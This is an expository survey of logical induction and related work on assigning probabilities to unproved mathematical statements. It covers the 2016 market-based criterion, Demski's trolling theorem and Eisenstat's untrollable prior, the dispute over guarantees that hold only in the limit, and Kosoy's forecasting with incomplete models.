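# Logical Induction after 2016: Its Reception, Its Successors and Its Value for AI Alignment

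## What logical induction proved in 2016

Logical induction is a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and of revising those probabilities as proofs arrive. Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor introduced it in *Logical Induction* (2016), which defines a standard for such probabilities, gives an algorithm that meets the standard, and derives several dozen theorems from the standard. All five were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the safety of advanced AI. In 2017 they published a shorter account without the proofs, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. They hoped the theory would eventually help AI researchers obtain guarantees about systems that reason about computer programs or about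 their own beliefs.

### A distant digit of π

Yuan (2016) opens *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* by asking for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π, and observes that most people would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 1/10. The definition of π already fixes the digit, and people are uncertain only because nobody has the computing power to work it out. Uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows is called logical uncertainty.

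Ordinary probability theory deals with uncertainty that observation can resolve. Suppose a coin toss sets the input to a computer, and an onlooker who knows the program missed the toss. The onlooker can't work out what the computer will print without learning how the coin landed. On seeing the coin, the onlooker can update by conditioning, the Bayesian rule that replaces P(A) with P(A and E) divided by P(E) after learning E. If the onlooker also knows the input but has not had time to run the program, there is nothing left to observe. Thinking alone should still change the probabilities, but conditioning on observations doesn't explain how.

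The laws of probability forbid assigning a 10% probability to the claim that a particular digit of π is a 7. Garrabrant and colleagues show this with the 87,653rd digit. If that digit is a 7, this can be proved by arithmetic, so "1+1=2" implies it. But if A implies B, the laws require P(A) ≤ P(B), so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning forces the probability to zero. The statistician I. J. Good had noticed the problem by 1950.

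Betting arguments, the usual defence of the probability laws, run into the same problem. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose money for certain, and the classical result is that only someone who obeys the laws can avoid one. But a bookie who has computed the digit can take money from anybody who still offers odds on it. Being safe from every bookie therefore requires logical omniscience, which means knowing everything that one's beliefs imply. An entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, describes an absurd consequence of this. If someone gives a probability of one half to the googolth digit being even and one half to its being odd, one of those two claims is false. A falsehood implies anything, including that the person will win a billion dollars, so a bet on the false claim ought to be worth half a billion.

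One fix is to let a reasoner break the rule P(A) ≤ P(B) until somebody proves that A implies B. Philosophers and computer scientists had proposed versions of this since the 1960s. It leaves open what probability the reasoner should assign before the proof, and in particular why 10% is a good answer for the digit and 20% a bad one.

### The market

Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in an imaginary stock market. Each sentence φ of a formal language has a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. On day n the reasoner posts a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for each sentence, and must buy or sell any number of shares at that price.

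A deductive process reveals proven sentences in growing finite sets, D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ ⊆ …. In a standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. A theorem prover running in the background could also serve as the deductive process.

A trader is a betting strategy that a computer can work out efficiently, meaning that the time needed on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. It places orders based on the price history, including that day's prices. It can work without any information about what the sentences it trades mean. For example, one trader in the paper compares the prices of φ and "not not φ", buys whichever is cheaper and sells the other.

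Most of a trader's shares are still undecided on day n, so the rule is to value its holdings in every "world" (an assignment of true or false to every sentence) that agrees with Dₙ and is propositionally consistent. A world is propositionally consistent if it has no contradictions that can be found with "and", "or", "not" and "if" alone. A computer can check this for any finite set of sentences, but it can't do the same for full consistency. Under this rule, a trader can profit from shares that never pay out. Suppose it buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all, and the deductive process then reveals "φ or ψ". At least one of the two is true in every remaining world, so the holdings are worth at least $10, even if neither sentence is ever proved.

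The standard itself, the logical induction criterion, is that no trader with bounded losses can make unbounded profits against the reasoner's probabilities. In symbols, let T₁, …, Tₙ be a trader's orders up to day n, let W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) be their net value in world W, and let PC(Dₙ) be the set of worlds propositionally consistent with Dₙ. The trader *exploits* the prices if the set

{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1, W ∈ PC(Dₙ) }

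has a lower bound but no upper bound. A sequence of prices P₁, P₂, … meets the criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it, and any sequence that does so is a logical inductor.

The logical induction criterion is much weaker than freedom from Dutch books. It allows a bookie who happens to know a digit to win a bet, or even a thousand bets, but it rules out any efficient strategy whose winnings grow without limit while it risks only a fixed sum.

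### A trader who sells sevens

The digits of π illustrate the criterion. Let the nth sentence be the claim that a certain digit of π is a 7, where the digit's position grows so fast with n that the sentences can be written quickly but not checked in time. Suppose that one in ten of these sentences is true, that no efficient rule can pick out a subset with a different share of sevens, and that the market keeps pricing the sentences at 20 cents.

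A trader sells one share for 20 cents and waits for the deductive process to settle it. Nine times in ten, the digit is not a 7 and the trader keeps the 20 cents. One time in ten, the digit is a 7 and the trader pays out $1, for a net loss of 80 cents. Ten typical sales earn a profit of 9 × $0.20 − $0.80 = $1.00, or 10 cents a sale. After a thousand settled sales the trader is about $100 ahead, and the profit has no upper limit as sales continue.

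Waiting for each share to settle before selling another limits how much the trader can lose. If it sold a share every day, it might soon have 500 unsettled ones outstanding, and in the worst world still possible every one of those digits is a 7, for a loss of $400. The possible loss would grow with the backlog, and the trader would no longer count as exploiting the market. With one share outstanding at a time, it never risks more than 80 cents on unsettled digits. An unlucky run of sevens can still leave it with a net loss for a while, but that loss is bounded if the long-run frequency really is 10%.

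So prices that stay at 20 cents violate the criterion. The rules require a trader's orders to change smoothly with the price, so this trader could sell a full share at 14 cents or more, half a share at 13 cents, and nothing at 12 cents or less. It profits without limit if the price keeps returning above 14 cents. Another trader with a narrower band does the same if the price keeps returning above 11 cents, and others profit by buying whenever the price is too low. To keep all such traders from making unlimited profits, the price must converge to 10 cents. The figures are illustrative, but Garrabrant and colleagues use the same strategy in their general proof.

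### Building prices that no trader can beat

The central theorem is that for every deductive process there is a computable logical inductor. This is not obvious, because the prices must satisfy the criterion against infinitely many traders, each of which can base its bets on the current prices. The construction combines all the traders into a trading firm and uses a market maker to set prices that limit the firm's profits.

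The firm starts from a list of every efficient trader, which a program can produce by pairing each possible program with each possible time limit and treating any program that overruns as placing no order. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Each copy scales its orders down so that it cannot lose more than its budget in any world still possible, and it stops trading once the money is gone. The firm adds all the copies together, giving trader number k with budget b the weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, and lets trader k in only from day k so that each day's calculation stays finite. With these weights, the firm can never lose more than $2. If any trader could exploit the prices, one of its budgeted copies could too, and that copy's share of the profits would eventually far exceed $2, so the firm would also exploit them. It is therefore enough to find prices that the firm cannot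 exploit.

The market maker computes what the firm would buy and sell at any prices it might post today. Suppose a rule raises the price of each sentence the firm would buy and lowers the price of each it would sell, keeping all prices between $0 and $1. Because the firm's orders vary continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some prices unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only sentences that cost $1 and sells only sentences that cost nothing, so it cannot gain in any world. The algorithm searches through fractions until it finds prices close enough to these to limit the firm's gain on day n to at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, so the firm's total gain by any day is less than $1. The firm therefore does not exploit the prices, and hence no trader does.

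Continuity also handles self-referential sentences, such as one that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell otherwise, the market would have no stable price. A trader whose orders change continuously with the price must pass through a point between buying and selling where it does neither, and the market can settle there.

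In the digits example, someone in the firm must be buying at 20 cents to hold the price up. That buyer loses 10 cents a share on average, so one with $5 to lose runs out of money after about fifty shares.

### What follows from the criterion

*Logical Induction* lists 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from reasoning under logical uncertainty. Its algorithm was designed to satisfy only two of them, computability and resistance to efficient bookies, and the paper then proves that ten more follow. This is probably the most impressive part of the result, because the ten look quite different from one another.

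Prices converge, and the limiting prices obey the laws of probability, a property called limit coherence. The price of every theorem converges to 1 and that of every refutable sentence to 0. A separate theorem shows that if the axioms leave a sentence undecided, its price converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. The proof of convergence uses a trader that buys low and sells high. If a price swung back and forth forever, the trader would keep making a profit.

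This alone would be unremarkable, because a program that gives every sentence probability 0 until it finds a proof also becomes certain of all the theorems. More importantly, a logical inductor learns patterns ahead of proof. If an efficient program generates a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, …, then Pₙ(φₙ) tends to 1, however long the proofs are. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, though no single proof covers all inputs. A logical inductor comes to expect one of those outputs on input n by day n, even if the program would take much longer to run. *Logical Induction* compares this with G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

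If a fraction p of the sentences in a sequence are true, and the sequence looks random to every efficient test, including tests that use the market's own prices, then the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to p, as it did for the digits. More generally, among sentences priced near 80%, about 80% turn out true in the long run, provided that this frequency converges. When sentences come in ever larger clumps, each all true or all false, even a sensible reasoner who says 50% each time will look badly calibrated for long stretches.

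A logical inductor also trusts its own future beliefs. Its price for a sentence today approaches what it expects the price to be on a given later day. Roughly, and again only in the limit, it gives φ a probability of at least p now, conditional on later giving φ a probability above p. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem prevents a sufficiently strong consistent formal system from proving the corresponding claim about itself, that whatever it proves is true. The probabilistic version avoids this obstacle because the inductor uses its future prices only with limited precision. For a sequence of sentences that each say "my price on day n will be below 80 cents", its prices converge to 80 cents.

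### What the authors left open

Garrabrant and colleagues said their algorithm had no practical use. They called its running time "abysmal" but gave no definite figure, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions. They compared the algorithm to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, an ideal that no computer can run but whose basic idea, to weigh many experts and reward the accurate ones, recurs throughout machine learning. They wrote that it was an untested empirical question whether a cut-down market with simple traders would learn logical patterns well in some narrow field.

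The theorems also give no limit on how long convergence takes. A price that "tends to 1" may take arbitrarily long to get close, and part of this is unavoidable. Suppose a computable formula gave, for every sentence, a day after which its price must exceed 99% if it is a theorem, and similar days for 99.9% and every stricter threshold. A program could then decide whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while also checking for a price that is too low after its deadline. One of the two searches would always end, but no program can decide provability, as was proved in the 1930s. The criterion also allows any finite number of mistakes. A logical inductor would still be one if every price on day 23 were changed to zero. The value of guarantees that hold only in the limit has been disputed since 2016.

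One of the 17 desirable properties is that confidence in a general claim, such as "every number has property X", should approach certainty as more and more instances are confirmed. Earlier work had shown that no computable method can have this property and also be coherent in the limit, so a logical inductor cannot have it. A logical inductor will come to doubt that any particular search will find a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, but it will never become certain that the axioms are consistent.

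The remaining gaps concern decisions. The algorithm gives users no way to focus its effort on a question that matters. David Corfield, who had written a book chapter on Bayesian reasoning in mathematics, complained in the comments under Yuan's post that this left out one of the most interesting parts of the subject, namely what gives a mathematician a reasoned degree of belief in a conjecture. Benson-Tilsen replied that a logical inductor would pick up any analogy that an efficient program could turn into predictions. Another commenter, Mike Shulman, found that philosophically interesting but doubted that many real analogies take the required form.

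Choosing among actions is also difficult for an agent whose program is deterministic. Only one action is consistent with the program, so comparing the alternatives means asking what would follow if the program produced an output that it does not produce. A logical inductor's probability for such an output goes to zero, and probabilities conditional on it are then not guaranteed to be sensible. *Logical Induction* gives reasons to hope that they would be reasonable before the deductive process rules the output out, but it does not prove this.

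## How true theorems can mislead a Bayesian reasoner, and Eisenstat's solution

A logical inductor does not learn theorems by conditioning. The logical induction criterion does not require tomorrow's prices to equal today's prices conditioned on the new proofs. Yet Garrabrant and colleagues listed an approximate fit with Bayes' theorem among the properties that earlier writers had wanted. A simpler design would follow Bayes' theorem exactly, by starting from a computable probability distribution over sentences and conditioning on each theorem as its proof arrives.

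Abram Demski, who had worked on such distributions since at least 2012, favoured a version of this design. He argued that a reasoner should take in new mathematical facts in a way its earlier self would endorse, since otherwise it would want to rewrite itself. But in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2016) he showed a serious flaw in the design. Someone who shows the reasoner only true theorems, but chooses which ones, can drive its probability for an undecided sentence up and down at will, which Demski called trolling.

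The post is older than *Logical Induction*, although the Alignment Forum dates it 28 January 2018. A sequel that links to it is dated 20 May 2016. The post also refers back to Demski's work on "logical Dutch book" arguments, and MIRI (2016) listed a post on these arguments as new in its February newsletter, so he probably wrote it that spring.

### Halving the odds

The simplest version of the theorem, which Demski credits mainly to Garrabrant, assumes that the reasoner's distribution P is computable, obeys the laws of probability for "and", "or", "not" and "if", and gives every theorem of Peano arithmetic a positive probability. Let a be an undecided sentence with a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

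The proof uses the fact that no program that always halts can answer "yes" to every theorem and "no" to every refutable sentence, even if any answer is allowed for sentences that are neither. Suppose that P(t|a) were above 1/2 for every theorem t. The negation of a refutable sentence is a theorem, so every refutable sentence would have probability below 1/2 given a. A program could then separate the two groups by computing P(s|a) for any sentence s and comparing it with 1/2. Since no program can do this, some theorem t must have P(t|a) ≤ 1/2. The troll can find one by trying theorems in turn.

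The troll then shows the reasoner "a implies t", which is a theorem because t is. The sentence "a, and a implies t" is equivalent to "a and t", while "not a, and a implies t" is equivalent to plain "not a". After conditioning, the odds of a are therefore

P(a and t) / P(not a) = P(t|a) × P(a) / P(not a) ≤ ½ × P(a) / P(not a).

If P(a) starts at 1/2, the odds are 1 to 1. One such theorem cuts them to at most 1 to 2, a probability of at most 1/3. The new distribution satisfies the same three assumptions, so the troll can repeat this with another theorem. The probability falls to at most 1/5, then to at most 1/9, and after ten rounds it is below one in a thousand.

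To push the probability up, the troll does the same to "not a". It finds a theorem t with P(t|not a) ≤ 1/2 and shows the reasoner "not a implies t", which at least doubles the odds of a. The troll can alternate the two tricks to keep the probability swinging as long as it stays strictly between 0 and 1.

Suppose the reasoner gives probability 1/4 to each of the four combinations of a and t being true or false. Learning "a implies t" rules out the combination in which a is true and t is false. Now a is true in one of the remaining three, so P(a) falls from 1/2 to 1/3. But t is a theorem, so the combination in which both are false is also impossible, and the reasoner still counts it. If the troll had shown it t instead, the reasoner would have ruled out both impossible combinations and P(a) would have stayed at 1/2. Showing t later would return P(a) to 1/2, but the troll can move on to other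 theorems before then.

Demski compares this to the Banach–Tarski paradox, a proof from the axiom of choice that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls, each the same size as the original. Someone who can't believe that conclusion may come to doubt the axiom.

The troll doesn't have to choose its theorems carefully. It can go through all of them in order, t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on, and show "a implies tₙ" each time. After n steps it has multiplied the odds of a by P(t₁ and … and tₙ | a). If this probability stayed above some positive number forever, then from some point on every remaining theorem would have a probability above 1/2, given a and the theorems already used. That would again separate theorems from refutable sentences, so the odds must fall to zero. The reasoner therefore can't protect itself by learning to predict the troll, even if it has far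 more computing power than the troll.

Demski worried more about a reasoner's own theorem prover, which might find proofs in a misleading order, than about hostile people. The troll can manipulate the reasoner's beliefs about many sentences that the prover will eventually prove or refute, as well as about sentences that will never be settled, where beliefs arguably matter little. The reasoner may therefore be confidently wrong about a sentence until the prover settles it. Demski's preferred version, which conditions on "t is provable" instead of on t, has the same weakness.

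### Conditioning on the order of theorems

During a discussion at MIRI, someone suggested to Demski that the trouble came from ignoring how the evidence had been selected. A person who sees mostly red balls from a ball pit should draw different conclusions depending on whether somebody picked them at random or was looking for red ones. Demski could not see how to model this for theorems. Sam Eisenstat found a way, and Demski wrote it up from Eisenstat's notes in *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018).

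The untrollable prior starts from a fixed distribution μ that gives every sentence some positive weight. It draws sentences from μ one at a time, and redraws whenever a sentence is propositionally inconsistent with those already accepted. The prior probability of a sentence S is the probability that S turns up in this endless sequence. Demski's older prior, from *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), used the same kind of sampling but required full consistency, which no program can check. Requiring only propositional consistency makes the probabilities computable to any accuracy. If S and "not S" each have a weight of 5%, for example, the chance that neither has come up after 100 draws is below 1%, so a program need not draw many more.

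Eisenstat's new idea was to treat the imaginary sequence as the order in which theorems arrive. When the theorem prover outputs S as its nth theorem, the reasoner conditions on "the nth sentence drawn was S", not just on "S is true". If the reasoner conditioned only on the truth of each theorem, Garrabrant's argument would apply to this prior too.

The protection comes from the next draw. As long as the sentences shown so far leave S undecided, the next draw is S with probability at least μ(S), because redrawing can only raise the chance of the sentences still allowed. So the probability of S can't fall below μ(S). By the same reasoning the probability of "not S" can't fall below μ(not S), which gives

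μ(S) ≤ P(S) ≤ 1 − μ(not S).

With weights of 5% each, P(S) stays between 5% and 95% until the theorems prove or disprove S. A troll who shows "S implies t" adds a way for S to fail, because drawing "not t" before S would now rule S out. But the chance of drawing S first stays the same, however many such theorems the troll finds.

The probabilities also converge. Take a sentence S that the theorem prover never settles, and a tolerance ε of 0.02, or two percentage points. Choose a finite set Φ of sentences, including S and "not S", that is large enough for everything outside it to have a total weight below μ(S) × ε/2. If μ(S) is 5%, Φ must cover more than 99.95% of the total weight. While S is undecided, each draw is then at least 100 times as likely to be S as to be any sentence outside Φ. This means that with a probability above 99%, draws from Φ alone will settle S before an outside sentence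 comes up. (A reader supplied this version of the step in the comments, as a more careful alternative to Demski's.)

Because Φ is finite, its sentences have only finitely many combinations of truth values, so the theorem prover can rule out combinations only finitely many times. After the last time, new theorems can affect S only through sentences outside Φ, and those matter with probability below 1%. From then on, P(S) can move by at most two percentage points. The same argument works for any smaller tolerance, so P(S) converges.

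The order in which the prover reveals theorems does not affect the limit, because the surviving combinations depend only on which theorems it eventually reveals. If it reveals every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the limiting probabilities obey all the laws of probability and give each theorem probability 1, even though the prior excludes only propositional contradictions.

### A prior that learns very little

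In practice, the bounds rule out large swings in probability for only a few sentences. The weights in μ add up to 1, so fewer than 100 sentences can have a weight above 0.01. For nearly all the rest, the guarantee allows the probability to swing between 1% and 99% before it settles. Mathematics also has many infinite families of similar sentences, such as "n has property X" for every number n, and only finitely many members of each family can have weights above any fixed positive threshold.

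Demski raised a more basic objection in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020), where he called the prior "dumb". It can't infer a hidden rule from examples. If some law governs all the sentences, the prior only accounts for it by treating the law itself as one of the draws. Seeing a thousand digits of π would therefore barely change its prediction of the next one, whereas a logical inductor learns how often each digit occurs. The prior doesn't learn about the troll either, and after a hundred one-sided theorems it still treats the next one as a fresh draw from μ. Demski suspected that this failure to learn was what made the prior computable.

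Alex Appel had already tried to add learning in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* (2018), nine days after Demski's write-up. An obvious approach would be to draw whole programs that print endless lists of sentences, so that the reasoner could come to trust a reliable program, but a computer could then never stop and report an accurate probability for S. Nobody can say in advance how long a program might take to print S, or whether it ever will.

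Appel instead used checkers, which are programs that read a string of sentences and accept or reject it within a fixed time limit. A checker can enforce propositional consistency. It can also enforce trust in a program by rejecting any string that contains both "the program outputs S" and "not S".

At each step, Appel's procedure adds a randomly drawn checker to a pool if it accepts the sentences so far. It then draws a sentence S and uses every checker to test whether S or "not S" could come next. It discards checkers that exceed the time limit or reject both. If some accept only S and others accept only "not S", it picks one of the two sentences at random, with probability proportional to the total weight of the checkers on that side, and discards the checkers on the other side. The choice is weighted because a fair coin would get half of all disputed sentences wrong forever. As real theorems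 come in, the checkers that match them remain, while those that conflict with them lose weight at every disagreement. Appel expected the prior to learn every constraint that holds and that a program can check in time, but described the arguments for this as "handwaving".

Appel also found that some useful constraints eventually reject both S and "not S", so the procedure must drop them. The prior would then become nearly certain that a rule which had always held would one day fail. Appel suggested letting the procedure halt in such cases and rescaling the probabilities, and reported that the results would still be computable, though with very loose bounds on the time needed.

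The other gap is that the method depends on S or "not S" appearing within a known time, but someone who understood a real theorem prover might expect neither to appear for an astronomically long time. Appel saw no way to reconcile that expectation with the method, and listed finding a hole in the construction as the first next step.

### Trusting an honest speaker

In 2020 Demski asked whether any computable prior could learn deep patterns and still be untrollable. He approached the question through filtered evidence, meaning true information that somebody has selected. The standard Bayesian treatment is to condition on "the speaker told me X" instead of on X, much as Eisenstat's prior does. Demski argued that a listener who does this cannot have all four of the following:

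- **Rich hypotheses.** For any set of statements that a program could list, the listener gives some probability to the speaker listing exactly that set.
- **Belief in an honest speaker.** The probability of X, given that the speaker claims X, is 1.
- **Minimal consistency.** The probabilities of X and "not X" add up to no more than 1.
- **Computability.** A program can compute the listener's probabilities.

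Suppose the first three hold and the speaker starts listing the theorems of Peano arithmetic. From the start, the listener gives some probability to the hypothesis that the speaker will list them all. This hypothesis keeps making correct predictions while its rivals fail, so its probability eventually passes 1/2. The listener believes whatever the speaker claims, so every theorem must now have a probability above 1/2. By minimal consistency, every refutable sentence has a probability below 1/2. As in the trolling proof, comparing probabilities with 1/2 would then separate theorems from refutable sentences. No program can do that, so no program can compute these probabilities.

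Demski labelled the result "Theorem(/Conjecture)" and wasn't sure the proof worked exactly as sketched. The proof might require the listener to give positive probability to one particular order of listing. A commenter replied that this condition holds automatically if the hypotheses are programs, and Demski agreed. The difficulty remains even if the listener doubts the speaker, as long as the listener gives perfect honesty some probability, because the listener's probabilities conditional on honesty are then uncomputable.

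Other readers questioned whether the result had much to do with filtered evidence. One thought the real problem was assuming that a listener can work out today everything a speaker will ever say. Another blamed the honesty condition, which covers claims at any time in the future, and proposed a version with a time limit. A reasoner could learn that version through Vanessa Kosoy's incomplete models, which predict only some aspects of the world. Demski conceded that, as research, the argument would be better framed as a negative result about giving Eisenstat's prior richer learning. That result is only partial, since he had not shown that a richer prior must be trollable. He also still found the standard Bayesian treatment compelling for everyday use, and had no practical example in which it fails.

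### How logical inductors escape

A logical inductor is computable and can learn rich patterns, but it does not meet Demski's other conditions at every moment. On any day, its prices may be inconsistent and need not reflect everything that its successful traders' strategies imply about the distant future. It learns to price the nth theorem on a program's list highly by about day n, but its price for a much later theorem can still be low that day, so no single day's prices separate all theorems from all refutable sentences. By contrast, a Bayesian listener who gives a hypothesis a probability above 1/2 must also give everything it implies a probability above 1/2.

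Demski connects this to how traders work. Unlike a Bayesian hypothesis, which has to predict everything, a trader can bet on one narrow class of sentences and ignore the rest, so it acts as a partial hypothesis.

Trolling fails for a related reason. When the troll reveals "a implies t", the market rules out the worlds where a is true and t is false, but no rule forces the price of a to fall in proportion. The swings must also die out, or a trader could exploit them by buying low and selling high. This holds for every computable deductive process, including one run by a troll that watches the prices before it picks the next theorem.

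A logical inductor also needs no information about who chose the theorems or why. Demski's example is the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show host who knows where the prize is opens a losing door. A Bayesian has to condition on the host's choice of door, not just on the fact that the prize isn't behind that door. Demski argued that a logical inductor would learn the right response from that fact alone, because traders could otherwise profit from its mistake.

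Conditional probabilities are still useful in logical induction for answering questions about what would follow if an additional axiom were true. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that conditioning a logical inductor on such an axiom gives another logical inductor, for a deductive process that also reveals the axiom. But a logical inductor does not update its prices from one day to the next by conditioning.

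Giving up conditioning as the rule for learning has a drawback, which Demski had pointed out in 2016. A reasoner that updates its beliefs differently may expect to do better by its own standards if it rewrites itself to use conditioning, even though that would expose it to trolls. He found the trolling theorem "concerning but not yet totally damning" for the Bayesian approach. Logical inductors avoid endless trolling, but they may converge slowly, so a troll could still mislead one for a very long time.

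## Whether guarantees in the limit are enough, and the theories that followed

Nobody can troll a logical inductor forever, but no theorem limits how long the trolling can last. The other guarantees in *Logical Induction* also lack such a time limit. In 2017 the blogger nostalgebraist argued that this makes the logical induction criterion too weak to show that an algorithm reasons well.

### The objection

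The criterion only concerns whether a trader can make unlimited profits. It puts no limit on how long the market takes to correct the mistake the trader is exploiting. The guarantee is therefore pointwise. The market eventually corrects the mistake each trader exploits, but there may be no single date by which it has corrected them all, as a uniform guarantee would require.

The 2016 algorithm shows how little a pointwise guarantee implies about any particular day. Trader number k joins on day k, so by day 1,000 the market includes at most 1,000 traders, and infinitely many have yet to join. If the program were changed to stop adding traders after some enormous number, the algorithm would no longer satisfy the criterion and the theorems derived from it would no longer apply, but nobody alive today would see a different price. nostalgebraist concluded that if such an algorithm worked well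 in practice, the criterion would not be the reason.

He compared two ways of finding where a function equals zero. Newton's method uses the function's slope to improve each guess. For x² − 2, starting from 1, it gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.414216, which matches √2 to five decimal places. The other method lists the rational numbers in an arbitrary order and tries them one at a time. It also gets as close as you like eventually, because some rational number lies within any given distance of √2, but it is useless in practice.

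Another participant in the discussion noted that no program can work out how long to wait for an accurate price. The participant argued that hoping for practical results is therefore like offering an exponential-time algorithm for a problem already known to have no fast solution. An impractical algorithm is often encouraging because someone may later find a faster one, but that can't happen with such a problem. A logical inductor learns useful patterns before its prices settle, but the theorems prove only that it learns each pattern eventually.

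### What a market can promise

Vanessa Kosoy, who had just adapted the method to forecasting, replied that much of theoretical computer science consists of results about limits. She regarded logical induction as a proof that certain goals are achievable at all. A Bayesian learner has no single time bound that holds for every hypothesis either. Its speed depends on the prior probability of the correct hypothesis, and if two hypotheses first disagree about the millionth observation, no learner can tell them apart before seeing it.

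Kosoy also pointed to structural risk minimisation, a method in statistics that considers simple classes of hypotheses before complex ones. Its error bound depends on how far down that order a good hypothesis lies. nostalgebraist thought this example supported his side. He argued that the method works because simplicity is a good way to order hypotheses, whereas the logical induction algorithm lists traders in an arbitrary order. Kosoy replied that one could weight traders by the length of their programs.

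A third reply was that a uniform guarantee is too much to ask, because a trader can have hard facts built into its program. For example, a block of three digits of π, far beyond what anyone has computed, has 1,000 possible values. There is no reason to favour any of them, so the market should price each at about a tenth of a cent per dollar of payout. A trader whose program happens to contain the right answer can multiply its money by 1,000. Longer blocks allow larger multiples, and there are always more digits, so there is no date after which every trader's gains are small.

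The algorithm limits how much each trader can win in total. The trading firm as a whole gains less than $1, and its copies of the traders can lose at most $2 between them, so no single copy's weighted winnings can reach $3. A copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars has weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, so it wins less than 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars. For trader 10 with a budget of $1, the limit is 3 × 2,048 = $6,144.

If that trader is the one who sells sevens, and earns about 10 cents a sale while the price is stuck at 20 cents, the market can keep making this mistake for roughly 61,000 sales. Like many guarantees in learning theory, the bound limits the number of mistakes but not when they happen. It follows from the construction, although *Logical Induction* does not state it in this form.

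This answers part of the objection, but the bound grows very quickly further down the list of traders. For trader number 1,000 with the same budget, it is an amount with about 300 digits. The bound is only informative if good strategies come early in the list, and the criterion places no condition on the order. So nostalgebraist seems right that meeting the criterion is poor evidence of good performance in practice. That doesn't undermine Kosoy's narrower claim that the existence proof is valuable.

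### Perfect prices fail the test

Alex Appel found that the criterion also rejects some prices that look ideal. A reasoner that posted, from the first day, the prices a logical inductor converges to would not meet the criterion.

The digits of π show why. On any day n, some digits are so remote that the deductive process has not settled them. The final prices put nine of the ten possible values of such a digit at $0, so a trader can buy n shares in one of those nine for nothing. The shares will turn out to be worthless, but on day n they are still worth $n in some possible world. Because the trader never pays anything, its losses are bounded, but its possible gains are not, so it exploits the market.

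One researcher found this puzzling but "far from damning", and reported unpublished work, mostly by Eisenstat, on a weaker criterion that would accept constant prices. A program can post perfect prices from the start only if its designer already knows what the deductive process will reveal, so it relies on foreknowledge rather than induction. The proposed fix requires a single algorithm to meet the criterion for every deductive process. As the researcher remembered the theorem, the weaker and original criteria accept the same algorithms under this requirement. The 2016 algorithm meets it because it works with any deductive process it is given.

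### Forecasting with incomplete models

*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, presents logical induction as "one answer" to logical uncertainty. Several later theories keep logical induction's market but change what the bets are about.

In *Forecasting using incomplete models*, Kosoy (2017) studied how to predict a stream of observations instead of theorems. A Bayesian forecaster normally needs a hypothesis that gives a probability to every possible future, but the real world is usually too complicated for any such hypothesis to be right. An incomplete model describes only some features of the world. Formally, it is a convex set of probability distributions over infinite sequences of observations, and it is correct if the true distribution is in the set. For example, a model might specify that every second bit repeats the bit before it and leave the other bits unconstrained.

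Kosoy proved that for any countable list of incomplete models, there is a forecaster whose predictions converge, with probability 1, to every model on the list that is correct. This holds even if an adversary sees the forecasts before choosing everything the models leave open.

The proof sets up a market in which gamblers bet against the forecaster. Suppose the forecaster gives only a 70% probability that the next bit will repeat the last one. A gambler who trusts the rule pays 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 and makes 30 cents. The forecaster chooses its probabilities so that the gamblers as a group can't profit, which keeps each gambler's winnings bounded. The shortfalls from 100% must therefore add up to a finite total, so the forecast approaches certainty. Other models can restrict probabilities without fixing them. If a faulty sensor reports one of three values at random 30% of the time,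 each value must have a probability of at least 10%, whatever the sensor is measuring.

The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and Kosoy did not consider how much computation the method needs. In the exchange with nostalgebraist, she guessed that someone could bound the total error in terms of a model's prior weight. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proved a bound of this type for a different predictor, a version of Solomonoff's ideal forecaster that can consult a reflective oracle. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device.

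Kusum compares the predictor with a hypothesis that follows the incomplete model wherever the model makes a prediction, and copies the predictor everywhere else. The predictor's total disadvantage in log probability is at most (K + C) × ln 2, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the hypothesis and C is a constant. If K + C is 100, the predictor can give a correctly repeated bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 100 times, since each such failure adds at least ln 2 to its disadvantage. Simple rules therefore have small bounds, which the arbitrary list of traders could not ensure, but no ordinary program can run this predictor.

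*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) presents a learner that both runs and learns quickly, but for a much narrower problem. In each round, the learner picks an action and an adversary picks any outcome distribution that the true, incomplete hypothesis allows. The learner is compared with someone who knows the hypothesis but not the adversary's choices. When a linear rule links actions to outcomes and both range over balls, the learner runs in polynomial time, and its total shortfall after T rounds grows roughly as √T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it loses 100 units of reward over 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round. Small changes to the setting, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (a higher-dimensional triangle), make the problem NP-hard. Kosoy and Pathak had proved a rate of T^(2/3), which an AI system, GPT-6 Astra, improved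 to √T.

### Decisions and games

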